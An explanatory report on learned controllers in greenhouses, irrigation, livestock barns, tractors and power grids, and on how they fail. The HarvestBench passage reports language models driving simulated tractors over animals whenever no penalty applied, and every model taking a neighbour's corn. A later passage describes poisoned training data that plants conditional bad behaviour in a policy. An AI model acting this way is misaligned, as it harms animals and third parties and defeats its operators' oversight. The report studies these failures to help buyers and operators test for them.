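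Hexafarms, a Berlin company, sells growers a system that combines sensors and machine learning to monitor and adjust growing conditions. *Can computers grow better crops?* (Holmes, 2026) reports that more than 50 growers in 13 countries use it. The article covers a €4.8 million funding round, and the gains it mentions are the company's claims. "Adjust" could mean that the software writes set points to the climate computer or that it advises a grower who enters them. A buyer needs to know which it does, and whether a learned policy chooses the set points or a model only forecasts the crop.

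### Irrigation trials in real fields

Irrigation is a relatively safe place to try learned control because an operator often has a day or more to correct a mistake. But a controller can always save water by underwatering the crop. A convincing trial therefore has to report yield as well as water use, and no reinforcement-learning trial in an open field appears to have reported both.

*Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (2023) compared three ways of controlling sprinklers on six almond trees over 15 days, with two trees for each method. The first was a learned policy, trained in a soil-moisture simulator in about four hours on a desktop computer. The second was the industry's standard method, which replaces the moisture that the weather is estimated to have drawn from the soil and leaves. The third watered the trees whenever a soil sensor's reading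 fell below a threshold. The learned policy used 9.5 per cent less water than the weather-based method and 3.8 per cent less than the sensor-based one, and kept the soil above the moisture level at which the trees' health begins to suffer.

On two unusually windy days in the trial, a safety check switched control from the policy to the weather-based method. When the researchers simulated a whole season without that check, the policy let the soil get too dry on 21 days, compared with none when the check was in place. A farm that used the policy without this fallback would therefore have a considerably worse system than the one tested.

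The researchers estimate that the equipment would pay for itself in half a month, but they assume one $295 control unit for a block of about 600 trees. In the trial, every sprinkler had its own unit. At that density, a saving of $1.08 per tree per month would take about 23 years to cover the cost. With one unit per block, a farmer would lose the tree-by-tree control that may have produced the saving.

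The review *Integrated strategies for enhanced drought tolerance in tomato* summarises a 56-day field test in which a reinforcement-learning system used 55 per cent less water than manual irrigation. It gives no yield for the test, and the size of the saving depends heavily on how wasteful the manual watering was.

Farmers have better evidence for forecasting and scheduling tools. The same review describes a three-year trial in which a learned model predicted soil moisture and a search algorithm set the schedule, saving about a third of the water with no significant loss of yield. In Nebraska in 2024, growers applied an average of 5.2 inches of irrigation to the sections of maize and soybean fields they managed themselves, while sections managed with scheduling tools received 1.2 inches less. Yields and net returns were statistically the same, according to CropWatch's *Using Irrigation Scheduling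 Tools to Save Water Without Sacrificing Yield*. An almond orchard in Parlier, California, may eventually provide a similar comparison. UC Merced's *AI-Powered Irrigation System Offers Opportunities for Communications as well as Farming* (2025) describes two neighboring test beds there, one irrigated by an AI system and the other by traditional watering.

### Livestock: much automation, little of it learned

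A milking robot works in closed loop day and night, usually without a learned policy. A cow walks into the stall for feed, and an electronic tag identifies her. A programmed rule checks whether enough time has passed since her last milking. If so, a robotic arm finds the teats with a laser or camera, cleans them and attaches the cups. Each cup comes off when the milk flow drops.

Learning can help the arm recognise teats in a camera image. Developers also use it in software that estimates, from a cow's milk, movement or chewing, whether she is lame, ill or ready to breed. The farmer or vet decides how to act on these forecasts.

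Feeding works similarly. Software typically calculates a cow's ration from her milk yield and stage of lactation, using formulas that nutritionists wrote. Machines that mix feed or push it towards the animals follow programmed schedules and routes.

Ventilation errors can do the most damage. A conventional barn computer follows a temperature curve for the animals' age, turns on fans in stages and moves the air inlets to match. It also maintains a minimum airflow to remove moisture, carbon dioxide and ammonia. In a closed, fully stocked barn in hot weather, a ventilation failure can kill animals within an hour, so farms install separate alarms and backup power or emergency openings. A learned controller should not control these safeguards. Vendors may describe a barn computer as AI even when engineers wrote all of its rules, so a buyer should ask which actions, if any, depend on a learned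 model.

### How driverless tractors see and stop

In a driverless tractor, unlike in a greenhouse policy, the learned part is usually the perception software, which has to detect anything on the route that is not on the map. The farmer or the planning software sets the route in advance, and satellite positioning keeps the machine on it. *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) describes a retrofit kit from Agco that, once it has a map, plans and carries out a simple tillage job with little human input. The AgBot T2, a driverless tractor from AgXeed, navigates with a two-antenna positioning system.

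TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, written by a manager at John Deere, describes how the company's driverless tractor works. Cameras give a 360-degree view around the tractor, and an onboard processor passes the images to a neural network. The network takes a fraction of a second to classify what they show and determine whether the ground is safe to drive over. The farmer starts the job from an app, can watch live video, and gets an alert if the system finds an obstacle or a fault.

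The article does not explain the rule for stopping, which a buyer should ask about. In a typical design, the steps divide as follows:

| Step | Learned or programmed | What to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the route | Programmed | Field boundaries, map errors, loss of satellite signal |
| Capture images | Hardware | Blind spots, dust, rain, low sun, a dirty or failed camera |
| Classify obstacles | Learned | Missed people, animals and objects, counted separately for each condition |
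| Stop | Programmed | Stopping distance with the heaviest implement on the worst ground |
| Alert the farmer | Programmed | The tractor stays stopped without a signal, and someone is available to respond |

Strictly speaking, a tractor built this way is not a self-learning controller, because engineers wrote the rule it acts on. It can still injure someone if its neural network labels an obstacle as clear ground, because the stop rule will not apply.

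Engineers can read a stop rule and test it with a tape measure. The distance a tractor needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the rate of braking. With a half-second delay and braking of 2 metres per second squared, a tractor at 10 kilometres an hour needs about 3.3 metres, and at 20 kilometres an hour about 10.5 metres. Wet ground or a heavy implement makes both distances longer. The cameras have to recognise a person from farther away than that.

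Nobody can check the neural network by reading it, so its buyer needs test results from many scenes, including people crouching in tall crops and animals half hidden by dust. A single accuracy figure is almost useless. If one image in 10,000 contains an obstacle, a network that labelled every image "clear" would be right 99.99 per cent of the time but miss every obstacle. Makers can reduce missed obstacles by making the network more sensitive, but the tractor then stops more often for blowing weeds and shadows, and a farmer who has dismissed 50 false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

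Few independent figures exist on how many of these machines are in use. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that six Thorvald robots from Saga Robotics treat 200 acres of organic vineyard in northern California at night, using ultraviolet lamps against mildew. California's workplace rules restrict driverless operation, and although nobody rides on the robots, a person in the field controls them. The county's agricultural commissioner keeps no inventory of such equipment, and this pilot is the only local deployment she can confidently identify. Where public officials do not count the machines, acreage and sales totals usually come from the manufacturers.

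### Price, connectivity and skills

The machinery industry expects adoption to be slow. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* summarises a report by Hexagon, which supplies the positioning system for AgXeed's tractor. One Hexagon executive expects mostly autonomous machines to start reaching dealerships within five to ten years, while another contributor thinks fully autonomous farms could be several decades away. In the near term, Hexagon expects hybrids that a farmer drives to the field and then leaves to work alone.

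Price is a major obstacle because farmers want evidence that the machines will pay for themselves, and much of that evidence comes from the companies selling them. Retrofit kits lower the initial cost for farms with compatible tractors. Buyers also depend on the maker staying in business to supply parts and software updates. Monarch Tractor, whose field trial California's regulators had been following, laid off 97 workers in November 2025.

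Poor mobile coverage matters most for remote supervision, because it can cut off the video and alerts that let one person oversee a machine from elsewhere. The Hexagon report therefore calls for equipment that processes its data on board and keeps operating safely when the connection drops. A farmer can check coverage before buying a machine by driving around the field boundary with a phone and noting where the signal disappears.

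The shortage of skills may be the hardest to fix. Farmers, dealers and repairers need training to maintain the new systems and find faults in them. According to Wageningen University & Research, even the specialist teams there underestimated the work and complexity involved, and their tests before the 2024 trial often did not go as planned.

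## How a single controller goes wrong

In the 2024 greenhouse trial, the algorithm stopped watering its tomatoes because it responded wrongly to a reading whose meaning had changed. The software was running as written. Learned controllers often fail this way, issuing ordinary-looking commands with no error message, so operators have to recognise the failure from the data or from its effects on the equipment. Faults shared across a fleet and deliberate tampering add further dangers, but a single controller can go badly wrong without either.

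### Unfamiliar conditions and rare events

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a controller was trained on and those it operates in. A neural network produces an output for any input, however far that input is from its training data, and the output alone does not show that the network is extrapolating.

This matters most in emergencies. Training usually adjusts a policy to do well on average, which depends mostly on ordinary days. A one-day storm that comes once in five years makes up about one in 1,800 days of a five-year record, so a policy can handle it badly with almost no effect on its score. Emergencies also combine conditions that the record may contain only separately, such as high demand and several lines out of service.

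Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, measured the effect of fairly mild stress. They trained policies to schedule 54 generators over a day on a simulated grid with 118 nodes. One kind of policy was rewarded only for keeping operating costs low. The other was also penalised for overloaded lines and short reserves, and the algorithm adjusted these penalties during training. Pan and colleagues then tested both kinds with every line's rating cut to 85 per cent, and with demand raised by 15 per cent.

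| Reward | Cost per day, normal conditions | Overload rate, normal | Overload rate, lower line ratings | Overload rate, higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost only | £1.58 million | 36% | 49% | 41% |
| Cost and penalties | £3.50 million | 6% | 16% | 9% |

The penalties made the policy much safer and more than doubled its cost. But an operator who approved it based on the 6 per cent figure would see nearly three times as many overloads once hot weather lowered the lines' ratings. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) also found that plain learned policies were brittle under stress.

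Real emergencies are much more severe than these tests. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a violent windstorm in 2022 that left PJM with 16 transmission outages and ten further possible failures to guard against. To prevent a cascade, PJM told a utility to disconnect some customers before anything else failed. Walter and colleagues argue that people have to make such decisions because situations will arise that were not in the models' training.

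An operator can often see distribution shift in the inputs before it affects the results. Demand, temperature or the number of lines out of service moves outside the range in the training data. The developer should supply that range in writing. New combinations of inputs are harder to spot because each input may look normal by itself. The controller's outputs may also show the shift, with set points that jump between extremes or stay at a limit for hours.

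### The gap between simulator and plant

A policy trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's errors. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues examined how much these errors matter for voltage control. Several of them work at ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern US states, and the team chose its tests to match grid operators' concerns.

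| Grid model | Size | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 14-bus | 14 nodes, 5 generators, 20 lines | Wrong line data |
| Illinois 200-bus (synthetic) | 200 nodes, 49 generators, 179 lines | Wrong line data, loss of busy lines, number of control actions |
| ISO New England | About 21,000 nodes, merged into about 1,200 | Loss of one or two elements, including cases absent from training |

The researchers imitated a flawed simulator by training policies on grid models with the wrong impedance (a line's opposition to alternating current) and testing them on the correct models. The error was 8 or 20 per cent on a single line, or a random amount up to 20 per cent on every line. Each experiment used 10,000 training episodes and 5,000 test episodes. On the 200-bus grid, policies trained on the wrong models still performed close to the best possible, typically correcting the voltage with a single adjustment.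 The errors had more effect on the secondary goal of reducing the energy lost in the lines.

On the New England model, Shi and colleagues trained a policy with 20 selected outages and tested it on ten new ones, over 5,000 scenarios. The policy cleared the voltage violations with one adjustment in every case.

The bottlenecks they report are modest by comparison. A method that chose among 625 fixed combinations of set points learned more slowly and adapted less well than one that could choose any value, but the more flexible method needed more computing and careful tuning. Training took about 18 minutes on the smallest grid and 25 on the 200-bus grid, most of it spent exchanging data with the power-flow program. The policy also adjusted more devices than it needed to. In 2,605 of 10,000 tests on the 200-bus grid, it moved all 17 tap changers, the mechanical switches that adjust a transformer's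 voltage and wear out with use. Shi and colleagues reduced these movements by rewarding the policy for each device it did not move.

These results are encouraging about wrong line data, but they are little evidence about other errors, because in every test the "real" grid was another simulation with its line data corrected. A control room must also handle late measurements, devices that don't respond to commands, and limits that nobody entered in the model. Some of the successes may also have required no skill, because the scoring on the New England model included a mark for cases where the outage itself had cleared the violation. Shi and colleagues asked how such policies perform in real operations compared with simulation, and that question remains open.

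Greenhouse records give a more direct measure of the gap. *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* compares GreenLight, a greenhouse simulator, with the indoor climate recorded in the second Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge. The researchers replayed the recorded control actions in the simulator and tuned 12 of its parameters to match the recorded climate more closely. In one compartment, tuning reduced the typical error in carbon dioxide by 1,759 parts per million. The untuned simulator's typical error was therefore at least that large, more than twice the 800 parts per million that the researchers used as a target. In the other three compartments, tuning reduced the error by between 63 and 113 parts per million.

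The tuned simulator's temperature error grew in two of the four compartments, and each validation period lasted only a day and a half. But tuning greatly reduced the apparent benefit of learned control. Tomato policies trained in the default simulator scored about 169 points, while similar policies trained in the tuned one scored about 90. Buyers should therefore give little weight to savings promised on the basis of a simulator that nobody has fitted to their own site.

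If the simulator doesn't match the real system, its predictions keep being wrong in the same direction once the controller is in use. For instance, a greenhouse might take 40 minutes to warm by a degree when the simulator predicts 20. Operators can detect the problem within days by running the simulator alongside the real system and plotting the difference between the predicted and actual responses.

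### A reward that leaves something out

A policy can get an excellent score and still ruin a crop if the reward gives too little or no weight to the harm. All numbers in the following example are invented.

A grower compares two policies for controlling humidity in a tomato greenhouse. Policy A heats and ventilates on every damp night. Policy B uses slightly less heat, and on one night in 500 it leaves the air saturated for six hours. The reward subtracts the cost of energy and a penalty of 12 cents per square metre for each saturated night.

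| Per square metre, per night | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy cost | 5.0 cents | 4.6 cents |
| Saturated nights | None | 1 in 500 |
| Average penalty | 0 | 0.024 cents |
| Average reward | −5.000 cents | −4.624 cents |

Policy B scores better, but suppose a single saturated night lets mould destroy a crop worth €40 per square metre. Over a 200-night season, policy B saves 80 cents of energy per square metre and has a 33 per cent chance of losing the crop, an expected loss of about €13 per square metre. Policy A would score higher only if the penalty exceeded €2 per saturated night. A short trial would probably miss the problem, because 92 per cent of 40-night trials would contain no saturated night.

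The greenhouse audit addresses this weakness by splitting the reward into parts. GreenLight's usual training reward is a single number that combines revenue from growth with the cost of energy. The researchers added seven named scores for factors such as temperature, carbon dioxide, humidity, lamps and screens. They trained some tomato policies on the usual reward alone and others on a mixture weighted 70 per cent towards the usual reward and 30 per cent towards the named scores.

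The two groups scored almost the same on the usual reward, at 168.8 and 169.5. The researchers then fitted a short decision tree, a set of if-then rules, to each policy's actions. For the thermal screen, the tree explained 84 per cent of the variation under the mixed reward and 65 per cent under the usual one. For the lamps, it explained 84 and 63 per cent. A grower could therefore have predicted the mixed-reward policies more easily, a difference the total scores did not show. The difference disappeared in the tuned simulator, so anyone who repeats the audit should fit the simulator to the site first.

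The audit has other limits. Its scores matched the ranking of teams by yield fairly well for cucumbers (a correlation of 0.83, across only six teams) but hardly at all for dwarf tomatoes (0.03). The audit also cannot detect a harm that nobody has named. For example, the profit formula in the 2024 trial had no term for yellow leaves and thin stems.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the missing item is an animal's life. Nine language models drove tractors in a simulated corn harvest, with two tractors to a crew. The models had no special training for the task, but they acted as controllers because their choices reached the simulated tractors without anyone's approval. When something blocked a tractor's path, the model could drive over it, swerve (usually using two units of fuel), or take a longer way round. There was no penalty for driving over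 an animal. The penalty for hitting a rock was ten units of fuel, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, which suggests that they understood the penalties.

The models drove over the animal in 0.4 to 98.8 per cent of their encounters, depending on the model. The farm lost a much smaller share of its animals, 0.1 to 5.4 out of 18 per shift, partly because a spared animal could block the way again. All these figures come from runs in which the models' briefing listed harvest, teamwork and an undefined "morality" as the scoring criteria. Brazilek and colleagues also ran the game without the morality criterion.

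| Model | Animals driven over, with the morality criterion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, had a drive-over rate of 17.8 per cent with the criterion and had no comparable run without it. The criterion made little or no difference to the last two models in the table, which do not reason step by step before they answer. When the researchers switched off this reasoning in Claude Haiku 4.5, its drive-over rate rose from 4.5 to 94.3 per cent.

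A more specific instruction worked better. When the briefing listed the treatment of animals as a scored item, the rate fell below 1 per cent in both models tested this way. The effect of the general instruction also depended on unrelated wording. The standard briefing contained four points about how the tractor moves, none of which mentioned animals. Removing them cut Gemini's rate from 39 to about 4 per cent and Sonnet's from 18 to about 3. A vendor's routine change to the operating instructions could raise the rate just as much.

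Sparing the animals need not have meant much less corn, since the model that killed the fewest also brought in the most corn. Every model also took corn from a neighbour's field, and the morality criterion did not significantly change how much they took. The game presented killing animals as a harm to weigh against the corn gained, but never presented taking the neighbour's corn that way.

HarvestBench is a game on a grid, and its percentages do not predict how many animals a real machine would kill. But its design does offer a practical lesson, which is that a real machine should stop when no valid answer arrives. The game treated an unreadable reply as an instruction to drive on. Such replies were rare in the published results, but the researchers excluded Claude Opus 5 because a content filter left 26.5 per cent of its encounters with animals unanswered.

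Operators can look for items missing from the reward by checking worst cases as well as averages, because the total score or the energy bill may improve while the longest humid spell gets longer. They can also list harms the reward leaves out, such as injured wildlife or unsaleable plants, and count each one separately.

### Wrong or stale sensor data

Even a sound policy will take the wrong action if its readings are wrong. If a greenhouse thermometer sticks at 16 °C and the target is 18 °C, a simple controller leaves the heat on because the reading never rises. A learned policy may be harder to predict, since it combines many readings and its training data may not include a broken sensor. A failed data link can cause a similar problem by repeating a value that was correct an hour ago.

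An accurate sensor can mislead too. The weighing scale behind the 2024 irrigation failure need not have been faulty.

In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained five policies to set the output of ten generators and reconnect lines on a simplified grid with 36 substations. The policies received the true demand throughout training. The researchers then froze the policies and replaced the demand figures with a forecast that was wrong by about 5 MW at a typical substation.

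Under normal conditions every run lasted its full 3,000 steps, but the number of steps with a line above 80 per cent of its limit rose from about 34 per run with true data to 58 with the forecast. When the researchers made the swings in demand 40 per cent larger, 49 of 50 runs reached the end with true data and 45 with the forecast. Using noisy measurements to correct the forecast through a filter raised the 45 to 48.

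This experiment probably understates the danger. The forecast replaced only 37 of the policy's 187 inputs, and the rest, including the load on every line, remained correct. A broken data link could corrupt many more inputs. The errors also came from a plausible forecast, which is a milder fault than a sensor stuck at one value.

Operators should investigate a reading that stays perfectly flat or a time stamp that stops advancing. They should also investigate when two neighbouring sensors drift apart, or when a valve opens fully and the measurement does not change. These checks might not have caught the irrigation failure, where the readings could look plausible and the obvious sign was that the plants were getting no water.

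### Slow drift

Pumps wear out, crops grow and customers install solar panels. These changes gradually alter the result of a given action, until the policy no longer suits the system. Walter and colleagues use the term "model degradation" for the decline in performance when current data no longer resemble the training data. Their example is spring 2020, when pandemic restrictions reduced weekday peak demand in PJM's area by an average of 10.4 per cent.

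That change had a known cause and a clear starting date. Gradual change is harder to deal with because, as Walter and colleagues point out, staff may struggle to tell when to retrain the model or switch to a backup. A boiler that loses 1 per cent of its output every month will have lost about 11 per cent after a year, but its output will never drop by more than about a quarter of 1 per cent from one week to the next. Comparing each month with the boiler's first month in service makes the decline visible.

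Feedback can hide drift for a long time. A greenhouse may stay at 18 °C while the heating valve opens a little further each month to keep it there. The temperature stays normal until a cold night when the valve is fully open and the controller cannot add more heat. Operators should therefore track how hard the equipment is working as well as the result, and whether staff are overriding the controller more often. Automatic drift alarms can help if somebody acts on them.

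PJM learned how much work this takes from two projects that only forecast or flagged unusual data. Volunteers built a forecast of power exchanges with neighbouring grids that performed well in tests, but PJM abandoned it because no dedicated staff were available to evaluate and maintain it. A second tool, which monitored market bids, needed constant repair after the market's data changed. A farm with no data specialists should decide who will do this work before it buys a learned controller.

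A controller that keeps learning in service may adapt to a failing pump and so hide a fault that someone ought to repair.

### Conflicts with protection relays and other controllers

Two controllers conflict when one keeps counteracting the other's effects. In a greenhouse, a learned controller may open the roof vents to lower humidity while a separate temperature controller turns up the heating to replace the lost warmth. If each responds after a delay, they can also make the temperature and humidity rise and fall repeatedly.

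A conflict with a protection relay can be more serious because the grid can lose a line. In the simulator that Hu and colleagues used, a relay disconnects a line after 30 minutes of overload, and the line cannot return to service for four hours. A policy might allow 40 minutes of overload to avoid an expensive change in generation, but the relay would disconnect the line ten minutes before the overload was due to end. The remaining lines would then have to carry that line's power.

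Hu and colleagues reduced this risk by including the relays in the simulator and subtracting reward for every trip. A policy cannot learn to avoid trips if its simulator has no relays, and it may learn the wrong limit if the simulated relay settings are out of date. For example, a policy trained with relays that respond at 110 per cent of a line's rating could treat 105 per cent as safe. If engineers later lower the setting to 100 per cent, the policy could cause a trip by letting the line reach 105 per cent.

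Protection and control can work against each other without any learned software, as they did in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

Operators may notice devices reversing direction at regular intervals, or heating that runs while the vents are open. On a grid, a line may trip again soon after the controller reconnects it, or tap changers may move more often. These patterns are easiest to find when the controller, the relays and the other control systems timestamp their logs from the same clock, because operators can then see which one acted first.

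### How fixed rules and people compare

Fixed rules and human operators are vulnerable to most of the same problems. Hu and colleagues also tested a simple fixed rule that matched generation to demand. It kept the simulated grid running for an average of 2,106 of 3,000 steps with true data and 679 with the faulty forecast. Under normal conditions, the learned policies lasted all 3,000 steps with either the true data or the faulty forecast.

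The simple rule did not account for the grid's battery, which could run empty or fill up. When the researchers added a formula that steered the battery towards half charge, the rule lasted all 3,000 steps in each of five scenarios. With true data, its average return was 2,952, slightly above the learned policies' 2,913. The researchers did not report how the improved rule performed with the faulty forecast, so it is unclear whether it or the learned policies would perform better with bad data.

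*Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) reports a more one-sided result from simulated short circuits that also disconnected lines. A fixed linear controller failed in every trial to stabilise the generators, while the learned one recovered from a fault it had not been trained on. But a controller that fails every time is a weak baseline, and a utility would learn more by comparing the learned controller with the well-tuned one it already uses.

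People make mistakes in routine work as well. PJM's staff read outage tickets to learn when new transmission equipment will soon go live, which Walter and colleagues call slow and error-prone. PJM tried to automate this with machine learning but kept the manual process because the software needed different preparation for each company's tickets. In the 2022 storm, the weakness was PJM's existing tools and procedures, which suited a single failure affecting a single limit. The growers in the second Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge also came last on profit.

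These comparisons give an operator a reason to test the current controller on the same bad readings and stressed days as its proposed replacement, since one controller's failure rate means little without the other's. They do not show that learned controllers are safer or more dangerous in general.

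## Failures that hit many machines at once

In a common-mode failure, one cause makes many machines fail or act wrongly at the same time. If a learned policy mishandles a cold snap in one house, the household pays a higher bill. If a manufacturer has installed the same frozen policy in 100,000 houses, they all respond to the cold snap in much the same way on the same evening. Shared software, a shared signal or a shared setting is enough to cause this, even if the machines do not communicate with one another.

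### Why failure rates hide the danger

Suppose each of 100,000 home batteries has a 1 per cent chance of being in the wrong mode at any given moment, and each can deliver 5 kW. If the faults are independent, about 1,000 batteries, or 5 MW, are in the wrong mode at any time. The number of faulty batteries hardly varies, because its standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31. A large grid easily absorbs an error of this size.

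Now suppose the batteries share a policy, and a flaw in it puts all of them in the wrong mode at once, 1 per cent of the time. The average error is still 5 MW, but there are long periods with no error and short ones with an error of 500 MW. Each battery has the same failure rate in both cases, so a buyer cannot use the manufacturer's reliability figures to distinguish between the two cases.

The N-1 rule covers the loss of a single line, transformer or generator, so it offers limited protection when a whole fleet of batteries fails at once. Planners could hold enough reserve for every combination of simultaneous events, but customers would have to pay for it. Britain's grid operator, NESO, has a policy of not taking extra action to secure the grid against all such events, and its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) reassesses whether that is still the best value. NESO estimates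 the likelihood of simultaneous events statistically because they are rare and the data are limited. Planners have even less data on a newly released control policy.

### How much power a battery fleet can move

At the evening peak, 100,000 batteries of 5 kW each can supply 500 MW. If a faulty update switches them off, the grid loses 500 MW. If the update makes them charge instead, the shortfall is 1,000 MW, because the grid loses 500 MW of supply and gains 500 MW of demand. The table compares these amounts with the largest sudden loss that each of two grids plans for, and with two real events in Virginia.

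| Event | Sudden change |
|---|---|
| 100,000 batteries stop supplying power | 500 MW |
| The same batteries switch from supplying to charging | 1,000 MW |
| Virginia data centres leave the grid, July 2024 | About 1,500 MW |
| Largest single loss of supply that Britain's security standard covers | 1,800 MW |
| Largest loss that continental Europe plans for | 3,000 MW |
| Virginia data centres leave the grid, July 2026 | About 3,800 MW |

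A fleet of this size would not overwhelm either European grid by itself, but about 180,000 batteries reversing together would match the British figure. A smaller fleet could do serious harm if the grid were already under strain. For example, a policy that responds wrongly to low frequency would act just after a power station had failed, when the grid was using its reserves.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Just after a sudden loss of supply, frequency falls at a rate of

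f₀ΔP / 2E

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power and E is the energy stored in the rotating machines. NESO recommended lowering the minimum for that stored energy, known as inertia, from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere seconds. At the lower figure, a loss of 1,000 MW makes frequency fall by about 0.25 hertz per second, compared with 0.21 at the higher one. Without any response from reserves, it would be half a hertz below normal in about two seconds, too soon for a person to act.

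Companies already coordinate batteries on this scale. In a scheduled test on 29 July 2025, more than 100,000 home batteries in California supplied an average of 535 MW between 7 and 9 p.m., according to pv magazine USA's *100,000 residential batteries in California tested as one distributed power plant* (2025). Sunrun coordinated two-thirds of them and Tesla the rest, so a mistake at Sunrun alone could have affected roughly 350 MW. The state grid operator's demand curve showed the change, but one participant told Inside Climate News that he noticed nothing different at home except in the app, and households would be unlikely to notice a wrong command either.

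A price signal can synchronise batteries even when nothing is broken. If electricity becomes cheap at midnight, policies trained to cut their owners' bills will tend to start charging then, and their combined charging creates a new peak in demand. Developers can miss this effect if they train a policy on one simulated house with a fixed price, because the simulated battery's charging doesn't affect the grid or the price.

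### What happened when data centres left the grid

The best measurements of synchronised automatic behaviour come from events at data centres. The centres' protection systems and backup power supplies caused these events, not learned control, but the events still show how a grid responds when equipment drawing thousands of megawatts follows similar rules.

On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. The grid's protection cleared each one correctly within 66 milliseconds. NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances* reports that about 1,500 MW of data-centre load nevertheless left the grid, all of it disconnected by the customers' own equipment, which switches to backup power when it detects abnormal voltage.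 Planners had prepared for large losses of generation, but not for losing so much demand at once.

A larger event followed in northern Virginia on 22 July 2026. Again the cause was a fault on a single 230-kilovolt line, and again the protection worked as designed. The timeline in the presentation by Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, which includes preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion, shows how the problem spread:

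1. At 7:56:09 the line disconnected, and equipment began trying to reconnect it.
2. Within 24 seconds, data centres had moved 2,970 MW to backup power.
3. With so much demand gone, voltage on the grid rose.
4. At 7:57:40 the high voltage drove away another 1,099 MW.

PJM, the regional grid operator, puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of Dominion's two figures. Frequency rose to 60.092 hertz. Operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the customers returned to the grid within half an hour. PJM reports no significant effect on reliability. The second wave is the most worrying part for anyone planning a fleet of controllers, because the first group's response created the condition that set off the next group about a minute later.

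By then NERC had issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level of warning, on 4 May 2026. It was only the third such alert, according to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026). Since 2022 NERC had analysed numerous losses of computing load that planning studies had not predicted. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that grid models could not predict how 77 per cent of the data-centre load NERC evaluated would behave in a disturbance.

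The alert's text, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies. They had to report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for failing to carry out the actions. Several would suit a fleet of learned controllers equally well:

- Collect the settings that make each site disconnect, and the voltage and delay at which it reconnects.
- Look for single faults that could make many sites disconnect together, and add them to the planning studies.
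- Review the effect on the grid when a site changes its settings or equipment.
- Test a new site at full load and, where possible, at voltages 10 per cent above and below normal.
- Install recorders that capture how each site behaves during a fault.

Installing a new version of the policy on a fleet of batteries is a change of settings. A grid operator that reviews the hardware once and ignores later software updates would therefore miss the changes most likely to affect every unit at once.

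Reconnection needs the same attention as disconnection. Batteries that all restart five minutes after a fault cause another sudden change when the grid may still be weak.

### Farm machines that stopped together

Farms depend on shared services too. On 10 and 11 May 2024 the strongest solar storm in about two decades disturbed the upper atmosphere, which delays satellite signals. Precise farm guidance relies on a base station at a known location, which measures the error in the satellite signal and sends corrections to nearby tractors. During the storm the error changed quickly and differed between the base station and the tractor, so the corrections no longer worked properly. Farmers in the American Midwest had to stop planting at one of the busiest times of the year.

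Some of the damage could appear weeks later. Farmers often save the planter's path and use it to guide other machines between the rows. If the saved positions were wrong, a later machine could drive over the crop even with perfect satellite reception. A farmer who kept planting through the storm would need to check the saved paths against the actual rows.

The storm would have disrupted the tractors even if their software had no flaws, and buying machines from several manufacturers would have helped little because they use the same satellites. A driverless tractor that can't determine its position should stop. This is usually safe in a field, but the farmer can lose part of a short planting season.

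Deliberate attacks have stopped farm equipment as well. The *Jerusalem Post* reported that a cyberattack in April 2023 blocked controllers that irrigated fields in Israel's Jordan Valley. Israel's cyber authority had warned of attacks, and some farmers had already disconnected remote access and switched to manual irrigation. They could do so because someone was available to open the valves and knew how much water the crop needed. The controllers were not self-learning, but a self-learning controller reached through the same connection would be just as exposed.

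### Tampering with data, models and updates

An attacker can misuse a learned controller without breaking into it, because falsified measurements can lead a sound policy to choose a harmful action, just as a faulty sensor can. The danger is greater when many sites use the same data source, such as a price feed or a weather service, because one false value reaches all of them. Operators can compare the shared data with readings from a sensor at each site that does not depend on that source.

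Poisoned training data is harder to detect. Someone with access to the training records alters some of them so that the finished policy behaves normally most of the time but badly in particular conditions. A test based on average performance would probably miss the change, just as it misses rare storms. Policies that developers retrain often, such as the Jiangsu voltage agent, are more exposed because altered records can reach the policy in use within days. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping protected copies of the training data and every version of the policy, and by testing each new version on a fixed set of difficult cases before installing it.

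The supplier's remote access may give an attacker the widest reach. Suppliers use it to diagnose faults and install updates, but it can also be used to stop or change every machine they have sold. In 2022, Russian troops took John Deere machines from a dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and found that they had been locked remotely and were unusable, according to CNN. A criminal with the same access could lock a region's combines at harvest. Before signing a contract, a buyer should ask who can send commands to the equipment, whether the buyer can switch off that access, and what the equipment still does without it.

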